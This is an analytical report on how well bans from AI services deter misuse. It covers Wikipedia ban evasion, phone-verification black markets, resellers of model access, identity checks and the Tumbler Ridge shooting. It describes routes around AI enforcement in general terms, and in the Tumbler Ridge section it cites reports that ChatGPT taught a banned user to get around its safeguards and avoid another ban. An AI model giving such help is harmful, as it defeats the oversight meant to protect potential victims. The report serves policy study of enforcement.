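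With only 996 people, the study could have missed a modest decline, and early 2021 was an unusual time in American politics. But unlike most of the other studies, it could track people across services and measure reading as well as posting. The Parler researchers point out that counting posts on one or two sites underestimates displacement, because people scatter across many services and often read without posting.

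Someone who misuses a chatbot is more like Parler's readers than like a banned influencer, who spent years collecting followers and can't take most of them to Gab. A phisher can paste the same request into another model in seconds and send the resulting email to the same victims. If the new model writes equally well, the phisher has lost only the time and money spent switching.

An audience's approval also encourages people to post. In the subreddits that Reddit banned in 2020, members' comments received higher scores from other users than their comments elsewhere did. Someone who posts abuse for approval may stop after losing that audience, but someone who uses a chatbot for fraud doesn't need an audience.

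Thomas and Wahedi distinguish between people who look for hateful content and people who see it because an organisation pushes it at them. Removing the organisation helped mainly by protecting the second group. On a chatbot, the user normally makes the harmful request, so a ban has no comparable audience to protect. The nearest equivalent might be closing a forum where people swap tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, but the model's developer usually doesn't run that forum.

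Some AI misuse does need an audience. A propagandist who uses a chatbot to write social media posts needs people to read them. But if the chatbot company bans the propagandist, they keep their followers on the social platform. The platform could do them far more damage by removing the accounts that publish the posts.

The large losses of reach after social media bans are therefore a poor guide to what AI bans achieve. A ban from an AI service can still delay and inconvenience people, and some will give up. How many give up depends on how easily they can open another account and how good the alternatives are.

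## How easily do banned users return, and do identity checks stop them?

Returning after a ban is often quick and cheap. Half of the people Wikipedia caught coming back had opened a new account within five days, and getting a fake account through a US phone check costs about 26 cents. Stricter identity checks should make returning harder, but almost no direct evidence shows how much they reduce repeat violations.

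### Who comes back to Wikipedia

Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, used Wikipedia's records of "sockpuppets", undisclosed accounts run by the same person. By March 2021 moderators had identified and banned more than 19,000 groups of them. Within these groups, the researchers found 32,661 pairs in which the owner created the second account after Wikipedia banned the first, or nearly four for every group that had any. They studied only the first pair from each group, which left 8,551.

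They then compared the first account in each pair with accounts that Wikipedia banned at about the same time but whose owners weren't known to have returned.

| Median | Accounts whose owners returned | Other banned accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Time active before the ban | 18 days | 4 hours |
| Edits | 15 | 3 |
| Different pages edited | 7 | 1 |
| Time between edits | 7 hours | 3 minutes |

The people who returned had also been less openly offensive. They swore less, and reviewers found one or two inappropriate usernames in a sample of 100 of their accounts, compared with seven to nine in a sample of 100 other banned accounts.

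Many of the other accounts probably belonged to vandals who made a few silly edits and got bored. People who had spent weeks on Wikipedia had more reason to continue. If AI users behave similarly, someone who has used a chatbot for fraud for a month is more likely to return than someone who made a single outrageous request, even if that request looked worse.

However, part of the contrast may come from how moderators find evaders. They link accounts largely by comparing behaviour, and three edits in four hours give them very little to compare, so some of the vandals may have returned unrecognised.

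The typical evader created the next account 4 days and 20 hours after the ban. The gaps had a standard deviation of 255 days, so a developer that watched for returning users for only a month would miss some of them. The figure also leaves out switches to accounts created before the ban. Someone with a spare account could have carried on immediately, and these records come from people known to run several accounts.

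Wikipedia banned the second account after a median of three and a half days, and in 68% of pairs it was active for less time than the first. So the bans did limit what these people could do, even though they came back. But they edited faster the second time, making six edits in those three and a half days, compared with 15 in 18 days on the first account.

In the other 32% of pairs, the second account outlasted the first. Its owner had typically chosen a less similar username and sworn less, but still edited many of the same pages. Similarly, a phisher who returns to an AI writing assistant can invent a new identity in seconds, but probably still wants emails that impersonate a bank.

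### The evaders nobody caught

Both accounts in each of the 8,551 pairs were banned, so the sample leaves out people who returned and avoided detection or who returned and behaved well. The researchers chose this sample to help moderators catch evaders who were still causing trouble.

It also means that we can't use the study to estimate what share of banned users return. Comparing the 8,551 evaders with the 55,027 other banned accounts would give a meaningless return rate of 13%, because the researchers had filtered those 55,027 from a list of more than 1.3 million banned accounts.

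Many ban evaders could be escaping detection. Niverthi and colleagues cite a 2020 Reddit statistic that moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders. To calculate this figure, Reddit presumably identified the other 90% by some other method, so the total would leave out any evaders whom neither Reddit nor its moderators recognised.

The figures for how long second accounts last have the same problem. An account that has gone unnoticed for three years isn't in the sample, and including such accounts would make evasion look more successful.

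### What the detection scores mean

The researchers also trained simple statistical models to spot evaders and scored them by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evader as more suspicious than a randomly chosen non-evader. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

The first model predicts whether the owner of a banned Wikipedia account will return. It scored 0.78, and most of the useful information came from the person's editing history rather than their language. The score is imprecise because only about 21 of the 2,555 test accounts belonged to evaders.

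After a new account has made three edits, the second model predicts whether it belongs to someone Wikipedia has already banned. It scored 0.85, but a model with that score could still produce many false alarms. It might catch 57% of returning users at a setting that also flags 10% of innocent ones. The researchers' test had about 57 innocent accounts for each evader. At that ratio, the model would flag 57 of 100 evaders and 570 of 5,700 innocent newcomers, so about ten in every eleven flags would be wrong.

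Matching accounts would be even harder in real use, because a live system has to compare each new account with every account the service has banned, while the test compared it with one particular banned account. Each extra comparison adds another chance of an accidental match.

The models did better once an account was already in trouble for breaking rules, separating returning evaders from other offenders with a score of 0.90. Given a returning user's account and about 50 banned accounts that might have been the same person's earlier account, a model included the right one in its top five choices 99% of the time.

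Under graduated enforcement, a developer could wait until a new account commits its first violation and then search for earlier accounts with the same habits, rather than try to recognise every returning user at sign-up. If it finds a convincing match, it can treat the phisher's violation as a fourth strike instead of a first and skip the warning. The phisher still gets some use out of the new account, but far fewer innocent people are checked.

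An AI developer has more data about its users than Wikipedia does, including payment details, device information and long private conversations. It might therefore link accounts more accurately, but it would be searching through much more sensitive material.

Niverthi and colleagues warn moderators against punishing anyone on suspicion of evasion alone. In November 2026, for example, a paying ChatGPT user complained that OpenAI had closed their account because of a supposed link to one it had closed earlier, according to the Chinese news report *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (凤凰网, 2026). The user denied ever having had another account and said that OpenAI rejected their appeal in about an hour. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the user or the company was right.

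### The price of passing a phone check

Many online services text new users a code to confirm that they have a working phone number. A large grey market sells these confirmations to people who want fake accounts. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge launched an index that tracks the market's prices for more than 500 platforms, and published an analysis of a year's data in *Science*.

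University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these average prices for the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The university's announcement mentions social networks, dating apps, cryptocurrency exchanges, Uber and Nike, but no AI service, so the prices are only a rough guide to what a banned chatbot user would pay. They are unlikely to be very wrong, because sellers can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms and adding another platform costs them little.

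A verification in Japan costs 19 times as much as one in the United States. The Cambridge researchers attribute this to the price of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID, and suggest that regulating SIM cards could discourage online manipulation. Their explanation is plausible, but a comparison between countries can't separate the two causes. If SIM cards are expensive in Japan for commercial reasons, a country with cheap SIM cards might adopt Japan's ID rules and see a much smaller rise in the price of verification.

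One country's strict rules also do little for a service that accepts phone numbers from everywhere. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other people can see which country a user's number comes from. Fake accounts on these apps are relatively expensive, and in the month before a national election, their prices in the country holding it rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where a person can register an account in one country and use it to influence another.

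AI services are more like Facebook in this respect, because only the developer sees a chatbot user's phone number. If the developer treats all numbers alike, a banned user can buy the cheapest number it accepts, wherever they live. Japan's rules would help only if the developer checked people more closely when their numbers didn't match their apparent location, which would also inconvenience migrants and travellers.

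Two recent laws may eventually provide better evidence than a comparison of countries. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that supply this market. The law had not taken effect when the index came out, and the researchers hope to track how it affects prices. Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers. But sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries, so the ban does not seem to have closed the market.

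Verifying a fake account can cost more than the advertised price because some attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. If a buyer had to pay for every failure, a 26-cent verification would cost about $1.24 per success at the first seller and 29 cents at the second. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise and block. Numbers from physical SIM cards are much harder to tell apart from a normal customer's.

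A platform can therefore strengthen phone checks by rejecting the cheapest numbers, but the effect is limited. Even at the Japanese price, a three-strike policy that catches one violation in ten would add only about 16 cents to the cost of each violation. Some services also let people reuse a number. OpenAI's *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion* explains that one phone number can verify the first API key for up to three accounts, and that deleting an account doesn't reset the count. This allowance is sensible for people with separate work and personal accounts, but it also spreads the cost of a number over three accounts.

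### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

In the best-known and most serious case of a banned user returning to an AI service, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it for breaking the company's usage policy. OpenAI decided not to tell the police because it saw no sign of credible and imminent planning.

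On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five pupils and a teacher at the local secondary school, before dying by suicide. About two dozen other people were injured.

As mentioned earlier, OpenAI's system for recognising returning users missed the attacker's second account. In her letter to the Canadian government two weeks after the shooting, O’Leary promised several changes:

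- OpenAI would improve its detection of returning violators, giving priority to the most dangerous, and would periodically review the thresholds at which its systems flag possible violence.
- It would keep refining its rules for contacting the police. It had already relaxed them so that a user need not have mentioned a target, method and time, and under the new rules it would have reported the account it banned in June.
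- It would set up a direct contact with the Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would direct distressed users to support services near them.

Only the first of these concerns ban evasion. The others are ways of reducing harm when a ban isn't enough.

Later reporting raised doubts about how hard it had been for the attacker to return. Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter* reports that they argue the attacker had no safeguards to evade, because OpenAI's customer-service advice explained how to open another account. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) adds that OpenAI would not comment on specific allegations in the lawsuit or answer questions about the second account. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

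OpenAI's help page now distinguishes between people who deleted their own accounts and people whose accounts OpenAI deactivated, and sends the second group to a separate process. The passage the families quote refers to a "deletion", so OpenAI may have written it for people who had left voluntarily. Even so, a system that makes it easy for ordinary customers to return will also help banned ones unless it can tell the two groups apart.

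Another 30 lawsuits followed in September. They allege that OpenAI's public-relations officials overruled safety staff who wanted to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI says this is false.

Later that month a journalist published details of the attacker's conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes the finding that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) reports that the advice included tips on avoiding another ban.

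If these reports are accurate, the ban changed the attacker's behaviour mainly by making them more careful. Deliberate violators can learn from a warning what to hide, and in this case the service itself seems to have helped the attacker learn it. Developers could reduce this risk by training their models to refuse questions about escaping enforcement, and by treating such questions as a sign that a banned user may have returned.

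### What one case can show

The case shows that OpenAI's detection system could miss someone it had banned for one of the most serious offences, and that a ban alone did not keep this person off ChatGPT. It doesn't show how often that happens. Even if OpenAI caught 99 out of 100 returning users, the one it missed could still result in a case like this. People who gave up after a ban don't make the news, and neither do people whose second account OpenAI closed within a day.

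The second account would also have been harder to match to the banned one before the attack than after it. Harrison Dupré infers from OpenAI's letter that the second account used the attacker's real name. Once the police had released that name, OpenAI had only one person to search for. Before the attack, it would have had to compare every new account with every banned one, and many people share a name. A system that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 new accounts would produce 1,000 false alarms per million.

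We also cannot know whether keeping the attacker off ChatGPT would have prevented the shooting, because the attacker could have used another chatbot or planned the attack without one.

A police referral concerns the person, so it doesn't depend on recognising their next account. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a farmer in Brazil whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. Police accused him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without the chatbot's replies. He spent 54 days in custody and had to stay away from his son after his release, whereas a ban would only have taken away his account.

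OpenAI has published little that shows whether its detection of returning users has improved. Its April 2026 statement on violence gave no figures. In October it promised a safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027, but as Rijo notes, it didn't commit to including the number of bans. The most useful figures would be the share of people banned for violence whom OpenAI later found on another account, and how long each of those accounts had been open by then.

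### Harder checks

Developers can ask new users for something harder to replace than an email address or phone number. The options differ in what they let the developer recognise.

| Check | What it ties the account to | How a ban can still fail | Honest people it may shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | A number | Replacement numbers are cheap | People who share a phone |
| Payment card or device | A card or a machine | One person may have several | Families and offices that share a computer |
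| Government ID | A named person | Somebody else may pass the check | People without an accepted document |
| Reviewed access | A person or organisation and its stated purpose | An approved user may misuse or share it | Independent researchers who can't easily prove their credentials |

OpenAI seems to have tightened the second kind of check recently. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology news site, reports that around 2 November 2026 the company began limiting how many paid ChatGPT accounts could share a device or payment card. Under such a limit, a person who wants many paid accounts needs many cards and devices, which cost far more than 26 cents each, though the limit doesn't reveal who that person is. It should be a bigger obstacle to someone running dozens of accounts than to a banned individual who needs just one more. The reported limits applied only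 to paid plans, so they wouldn't stop anyone from returning to the free version.

OpenAI's organisation verification for API customers uses an identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. That is about 19 times as long as the typical Wikipedia evader waited before opening another account, so the limit could seriously delay a banned person who has only one document, though it still allows four organisations a year. OpenAI would do better to keep a record of the documents of people it has banned and refuse them altogether. The 90-day limit would then mainly restrain people who want to verify several organisations at once.

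Verifying an organisation doesn't identify the people who use its products. Even if a firm that makes a writing assistant passes verification, a phisher may still need only an email address to sign up for the assistant, unless the firm runs its own checks.

### Access for approved people only

The strictest approach is to reserve the most dangerous capabilities for people the developer has reviewed, as OpenAI does with Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security professionals. OpenAI says that verifying an identity isn't enough to get its specialist cybersecurity models. Each approval covers a particular person or service, a particular project and a particular model, and the higher of the programme's two levels requires separate approval. Before using GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, customers also have to list the network addresses their requests will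 come from.

These conditions make a ban a much more serious loss. Someone who loses this access can't replace it with a new phone number, because they would have to pass another review under a different identity and with a believable reason for wanting the model. A stolen or borrowed login is also less useful if OpenAI accepts requests only from the approved customer's network. Penalties deter best when users have something valuable to lose, as approved users do.

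Trusted access doesn't prevent misuse that ordinary models can support. A phisher doesn't need a specialist hacking model to write a convincing fake email from a bank. The approach is best suited to areas such as advanced hacking or biology, where the most capable models can help an attacker in ways that ordinary ones can't.

### Do identity checks reduce repeat violations?

Identity checks ought to stop banned users from returning, but the evidence from other online services is indirect. Niverthi and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that ban evasion may be easy to detect on a site like eBay, which collects bank details, and very difficult to detect on sites that don't ask for personal information. The Cambridge prices show that obstacles can make fake accounts more expensive, but not how many banned users give up because of the expense.

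A simple comparison of verified and unverified users wouldn't show whether identity checks reduce misuse. People who plan to break the rules have the most reason to avoid handing over a passport, so verified users would probably behave better even if the check didn't change anyone's behavior. Suppose 20 of a service's 1,000 users misuse it, and 500 users take an optional identity check, including only two of the 20. The misuse rate would be 0.4% among verified users and 3.6% among the rest, even though the check prevented no violations.

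Comparing the number of ban evaders detected before and after a service introduces an identity check could make the check look less effective than it is. A service that starts asking for identity documents can recognise returning users it used to miss, so recorded ban evasion might rise in the first months even as actual evasion fell.

The best available way to test identity checks would be to introduce them gradually. A developer could require them in some countries several months before others, then compare how much misuse it found in each, including misuse on accounts it couldn't link to anybody. It would also need to know how many honest customers abandoned the sign-up form. Developers often launch features country by country anyway, so a test like this wouldn't have to leave a known dangerous user unpunished.

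Identity checks could also deter people who have never been banned, because someone who has shown the developer a passport has more reason to fear prosecution. This effect could be larger than the effect on returning users, since it applies to everyone who verifies their identity with their own document.

### Privacy, exclusion and borrowed identities

These identity checks pose an especially high privacy risk for chatbot users. Mother Jones quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives, and that some use it as a therapist. Linking those conversations to a government ID would make a data leak far more damaging and could discourage people from asking about an illness or an abusive partner. Wikipedia doesn't require contributors to give personal details, partly because exposure could threaten some people's careers or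 safety.

In principle, the once-in-a-lifetime identifiers that Friedman and Resnick proposed would let a developer turn away a banned person without storing their name with their chats. People would still have to trust the intermediary that checked their passports, and the system would not help anyone without a passport.

Identity checks lock out people who can't produce an accepted document, just as a ban would, even though they may have done nothing wrong. They may include refugees, teenagers and residents of countries whose papers the checking company can't read. Losing access is serious when people use the service to study or look for work. Niverthi and colleagues raise a similar concern that overly strict automated checks can put off newcomers and deepen existing inequalities. Requiring documents only for the riskiest capabilities would affect far fewer people who lack them.

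Identity checks also create a market for verified accounts. A check confirms who opened an account, but not who is using it a month later. Some people will sell or lend their verified accounts, and others will have theirs stolen. The trade in phone verifications shows how openly such a market can operate when its product is cheap to produce.

Verified accounts should be harder to supply, because a dealer can't add real people the way a SIM farm adds phone numbers. If the developer bans the verified person as well as the account, that person can't verify another account to sell. This gives people a reason not to sell their login, provided they know about the rule and want to keep their own access. Someone who never uses the service loses nothing by selling, and a victim of identity theft may learn of the ban only when they first try to sign up.

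## Does misuse shut out by one AI developer move to resellers or other models?

Some misuse does move to resellers or other models, but no public study has measured how much. A banned user who can't open another account can buy access to the same model from a reseller, switch to another company's model, or download a model and run it privately. Resellers can replace banned accounts within hours, although most of their customers seem to be ordinary programmers, students and academics in places the developers don't serve. Researchers have measured displacement better outside AI, where police takedowns of illegal online services reduced attacks for a few weeks at a time.

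### Resellers of the same model

A customer uses a reseller by setting their software to send requests to the reseller's server. The server forwards each request to the developer through one of the reseller's accounts, then returns the answer.

The largest published example is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

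According to Anthropic, when it bans one account in a network like this, a new one takes its place. It doesn't say how many accounts it banned or how quickly the replacements appeared. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, writes that suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. Qian relied partly on informal conversations, but the claim is plausible because banning an account leaves the businesses behind it in place. Some of these businesses supply accounts, others supply foreign phone numbers or payment cards, and others deal with customers.

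Bans also cost resellers very little per request. The accounts in Anthropic's case averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, so if each account had cost $50, the cost per exchange would be about 7.5 cents. If each had cost 26 cents, the price of a US phone verification, it would be about 0.04 cents.

Some resellers make money from opening accounts. Okta, a company that sells sign-up security, investigated a reseller called Poison Claude, which charged 5% to 15% of the official price. It kept prices this low by pooling accounts that came with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service gave new customers. The free credit can be worth far more to such a reseller than the account costs to open, so the developer can do more by restricting free credit than by banning accounts faster. Anthropic says it has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups,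 the routes that fraudsters most often exploited.

Stricter identity checks may not price resellers out either. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that suppliers can respond by using AI-generated documents or by paying people in poorer countries to pass the check in person. In an earlier trade, dealers sold iris scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30 each. If a verified Claude account cost $30 and lasted 670 exchanges, the check would add less than 5 cents to each exchange.

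### Why a reseller's customers have little to fear

Graduated enforcement works badly against someone who buys from a reseller, because the developer penalises the reseller's account. The developer sees the reseller's network address and cannot reliably tell the customers apart. Safety identifiers would help only if the reseller sent accurate ones, and doing so would make its business easier to detect.

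Suppose a phisher sends requests through a network of 20,000 accounts that assigns each request to an account at random, and the developer detects ten of the phisher's requests. The ten resulting strikes have a 99.8% chance of landing on ten different accounts. Under a three-strike rule, a customer using their own account would have lost it at the third strike. The phisher's strikes may instead count toward bans on accounts that other customers are using.

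The reseller could discipline its own customers, since dropping someone whose requests kept getting accounts banned would save money. But a reseller that gets its accounts for almost nothing has little reason to do this. According to Okta, many of these services don't ask customers for personal information, and a customer dropped by one reseller could presumably sign up with another.

### Who buys from resellers

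Most of the known demand comes from people whom developers exclude because of their location. Qian found that customers in China include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. Some want a lower price as well as access, since resellers there often charge 70% to 90% less than Anthropic. The trade is fairly open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

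Businesses find ways around the regional rules too. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that companies from restricted regions kept using its services, for example through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic then barred any company more than half owned by businesses based in those regions.

These customers break Anthropic's rules, but a student in Beijing who uses Claude to debug homework hasn't turned to a reseller after being banned for fraud. Counting resellers' accounts would therefore greatly overstate how much harmful use has moved to resellers.

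The regional restrictions may still make harmful use easier by sending ordinary customers to resellers. Those customers keep the resellers in business, and someone planning a cyberattack can hide among the ordinary users. A reseller that served only criminals would have fewer customers, and its traffic would stand out more.

Few reliable figures exist on the size of the market. Two resellers that Okta examined, Poison Claude and Ecomagent, exposed their user counts by mistake, and each had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta thinks the Chinese-language services are much larger.

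Anthropic estimated in its stock-market filing that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate covers more than resellers, and Anthropic didn't identify the customers. The company warned that some might return through replacement accounts, which could bring back revenue from them.

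### Do customers get the model they pay for?

A reseller can advertise an expensive model and supply a cheap one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services "shadow APIs". They identified 17 that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, mostly by authors in places such as China where access is restricted. They tested eight models at each of three popular services.

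The researchers sent each service a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match wasn't the advertised model.

| Closest match | Cases |
|---|---|
| The advertised model | 10 |
| The advertised model, but with unusually different answers | 3 |
| A weaker model | 6 |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 |
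| An earlier version of the advertised model | 1 |

Mismatches in which the reseller appears to supply a weaker model than advertised are consistent with fraud. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled a small Chinese model. But a reseller has little reason to supply a better model than the customer paid for, so mismatches in that direction may be errors or a side effect of how the reseller routes requests. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models they had set up themselves, it was right 96% of the time. They treat a mismatch as supporting evidence rather than proof.

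A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee good answers either. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a medical exam through Google's own API and about 37% through all three shadow APIs, even though the fingerprint matched each time. The study doesn't establish why.

The problem has continued with newer models. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Answers differed measurably from the official model's at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the developer, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 7% of the time. Wu and colleagues didn't choose the resellers at random, and they excluded services without an English interface, so the results provide little evidence about the Chinese market. They couldn't tell which model a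 reseller had used.

This unreliability makes equivalent access harder to regain. Five of the resellers also reported thousands more input tokens, the units of text developers charge for, than the official API did for identical requests. A banned user who turns to a reseller may pay for a leading model, receive something worse and have nobody to complain to.

A banned user can't count on a resold model being easier to misuse. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. With one disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower through the shadow APIs (about 0.67) than through Google (0.90). With another, GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher through one of the shadow APIs (0.04) than through OpenAI (0.02).

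### Rival commercial models

Some resellers connect to several developers' models, so their customers can use a rival developer's model without opening an account with that developer. Okta notes that this limits the disruption when one developer closes the reseller's accounts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest public case of an operation continuing without one developer's help. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. The plan included spreading hostile comments through fake accounts and sending complaints to Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help.

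Two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report clearly about the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. It found matching posts and memes online that its models didn't seem to have produced.

This doesn't prove that another model planned the campaign, since the user described a programme with hundreds of staff who could have planned it themselves. The user also claimed that colleagues had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that people can run on their own computers, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

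This case also involved a refused request rather than a ban. The user kept the account, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had continued. If OpenAI had banned the user in mid-October, it would have seen only that the requests stopped.

The campaign had little effect. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and most of the posts got no response. According to the user, social platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

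Propaganda written with ChatGPT often fails too, so it would be wrong to credit this failure to ChatGPT's refusal. In a separate Russian-linked operation, a user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and different accounts posted six of them. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57. OpenAI thinks the number of followers mattered more than the use of AI. A propagandist who already has a large audience would probably lose little by switching to a rival model.

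### Models that anyone can download

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't see their requests, warn them, ban them or withdraw the files. That person can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

Downloadable models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

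Moving people to a weaker model can still reduce harm. Suppose a developer bans 100 hackers who would each have carried out ten successful attacks with its model. If 40 give up and the other 60 manage only five attacks each with a downloaded model, the total falls from 1,000 to 300. The ban has prevented 70% of the attacks even though more than half of the hackers moved. If they were phishers and the downloaded model wrote equally good emails, the total would fall only to 600.

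If a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, a six-month lag also gives companies time to find and fix such flaws before attackers can use a downloaded model without supervision. The benefit depends on how much of that time the companies use.

But this reasoning assumes that the closed model was helping the hackers. If it already blocked nine of every ten harmful requests, a somewhat weaker model that answers all ten could be more useful to them. A ban could then push them towards a better tool and leave the developer unable to see what they do.

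Large models also need expensive computers, so most individuals who wanted to use Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have to rent access from a hosting company, which could ban them too. An organised group with its own servers could run the model itself. Downloadable models therefore weaken bans mainly against organised groups, which bans already affect less than anyone else.

Resellers may be helping downloadable models catch up. Anthropic accused three companies, including Moonshot, of using Claude's outputs to train their own models, and attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. It warns that models built this way probably won't keep Claude's safeguards. But Anthropic competes with these companies and hasn't shown how much the exchanges improved their models. If the exchanges did help, failing to stop resellers could make later bans less effective, because banned users would have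 better alternatives.

### What happened when France punished file sharing

France tried graduated enforcement against illegal downloading under a 2009 law known as Hadopi, the name of the agency that enforced it. If the agency detected copyrighted files being shared over someone's internet connection, it sent a warning email. A second offence brought another warning, and a third could lead to court. Until 2013, a judge could suspend the person's internet access. The agency monitored only peer-to-peer networks, where people send files directly to each other, and not streaming or download sites.

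*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) found signs of deterrence when it compared iTunes sales in France with those in five other European countries. After the French public became aware of France's anti-piracy law, song sales rose 22.5% and album sales 25% relative to the other countries. Sales rose more for heavily pirated genres such as rap, as would be expected if the law deterred piracy. The increase began before the agency had sent any warnings, so if the law raised sales, it probably did so through publicity.

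Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) reached the opposite conclusion in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*. They surveyed 2,000 French internet users and found that the law didn't deter people from piracy or reduce how much pirates downloaded. They also found evidence that people who understood the law and knew of alternatives moved from peer-to-peer networks to channels the agency didn't monitor.

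Both findings could be partly right, because one is based on purchases and the other on a survey about piracy. Some people may have started buying music while committed pirates switched websites. But iTunes sales may have grown faster in France for some other reason, and people may not answer surveys about illegal downloading honestly.

An AI developer has much the same problem as the French agency, because it can monitor only its own service. If the agency had judged the law by the number of offences on peer-to-peer networks, it would have counted everyone who switched to a streaming site as deterred.

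### What happened when police closed attack services

Police action against "booters" more closely resembles action against AI resellers. Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or game server with traffic until it stops working. Like resellers, they let people with little skill buy a harmful service cheaply.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, found that attacks fell for about ten weeks after American authorities seized 15 booter websites in December 2018. British police bought search advertisements telling people interested in booters that such attacks are illegal. While the advertisements ran, attacks stopped growing in the UK but kept rising in the United States. The comparison suggests that some potential customers will stay away if warned of the risk before they start.

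A larger operation began in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the booters police seized in the first wave came back under new web addresses, typically within a day. The first wave still cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for no more than about six weeks. A second wave in 2023 had little effect, and every booter seized in it returned.

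The returning booters could rebuild a website in a day, but they couldn't bring back their customers as quickly. They had lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, even though their new addresses closely resembled the old ones.

When an AI developer bans a reseller's accounts, the reseller keeps its website, name and customers, who may notice only a short interruption. Closing the website could do more damage, but the developer needs another company or the police to do it. Okta reported the reseller Poison Claude to Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online and hides where they are hosted. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the reseller's main site but, as of mid-July 2026, had declined to act against its second address.

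### What developers tell each other

If developers shared information about the people they ban, switching to a rival would be harder. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. An indicator might be a network address or payment card linked to many fraudulent accounts. A developer that received one could check its own customers for a match.

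The one result Anthropic has published is that, in some of the distillation cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors behave the same way on their own services, which helped Anthropic identify who was responsible. Anthropic hasn't said whether any of those companies closed accounts because of its information, or whether the actors then stopped. Its announcement also concerns commercial copying, so it doesn't show that developers warn each other about individual fraudsters.

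Banned users can evade information sharing between developers by changing their IP address and payment card. Sharing should work better against large networks, which leave many traces, than against one person with a new phone. It could also cause someone wrongly banned by one developer to lose access to several services.

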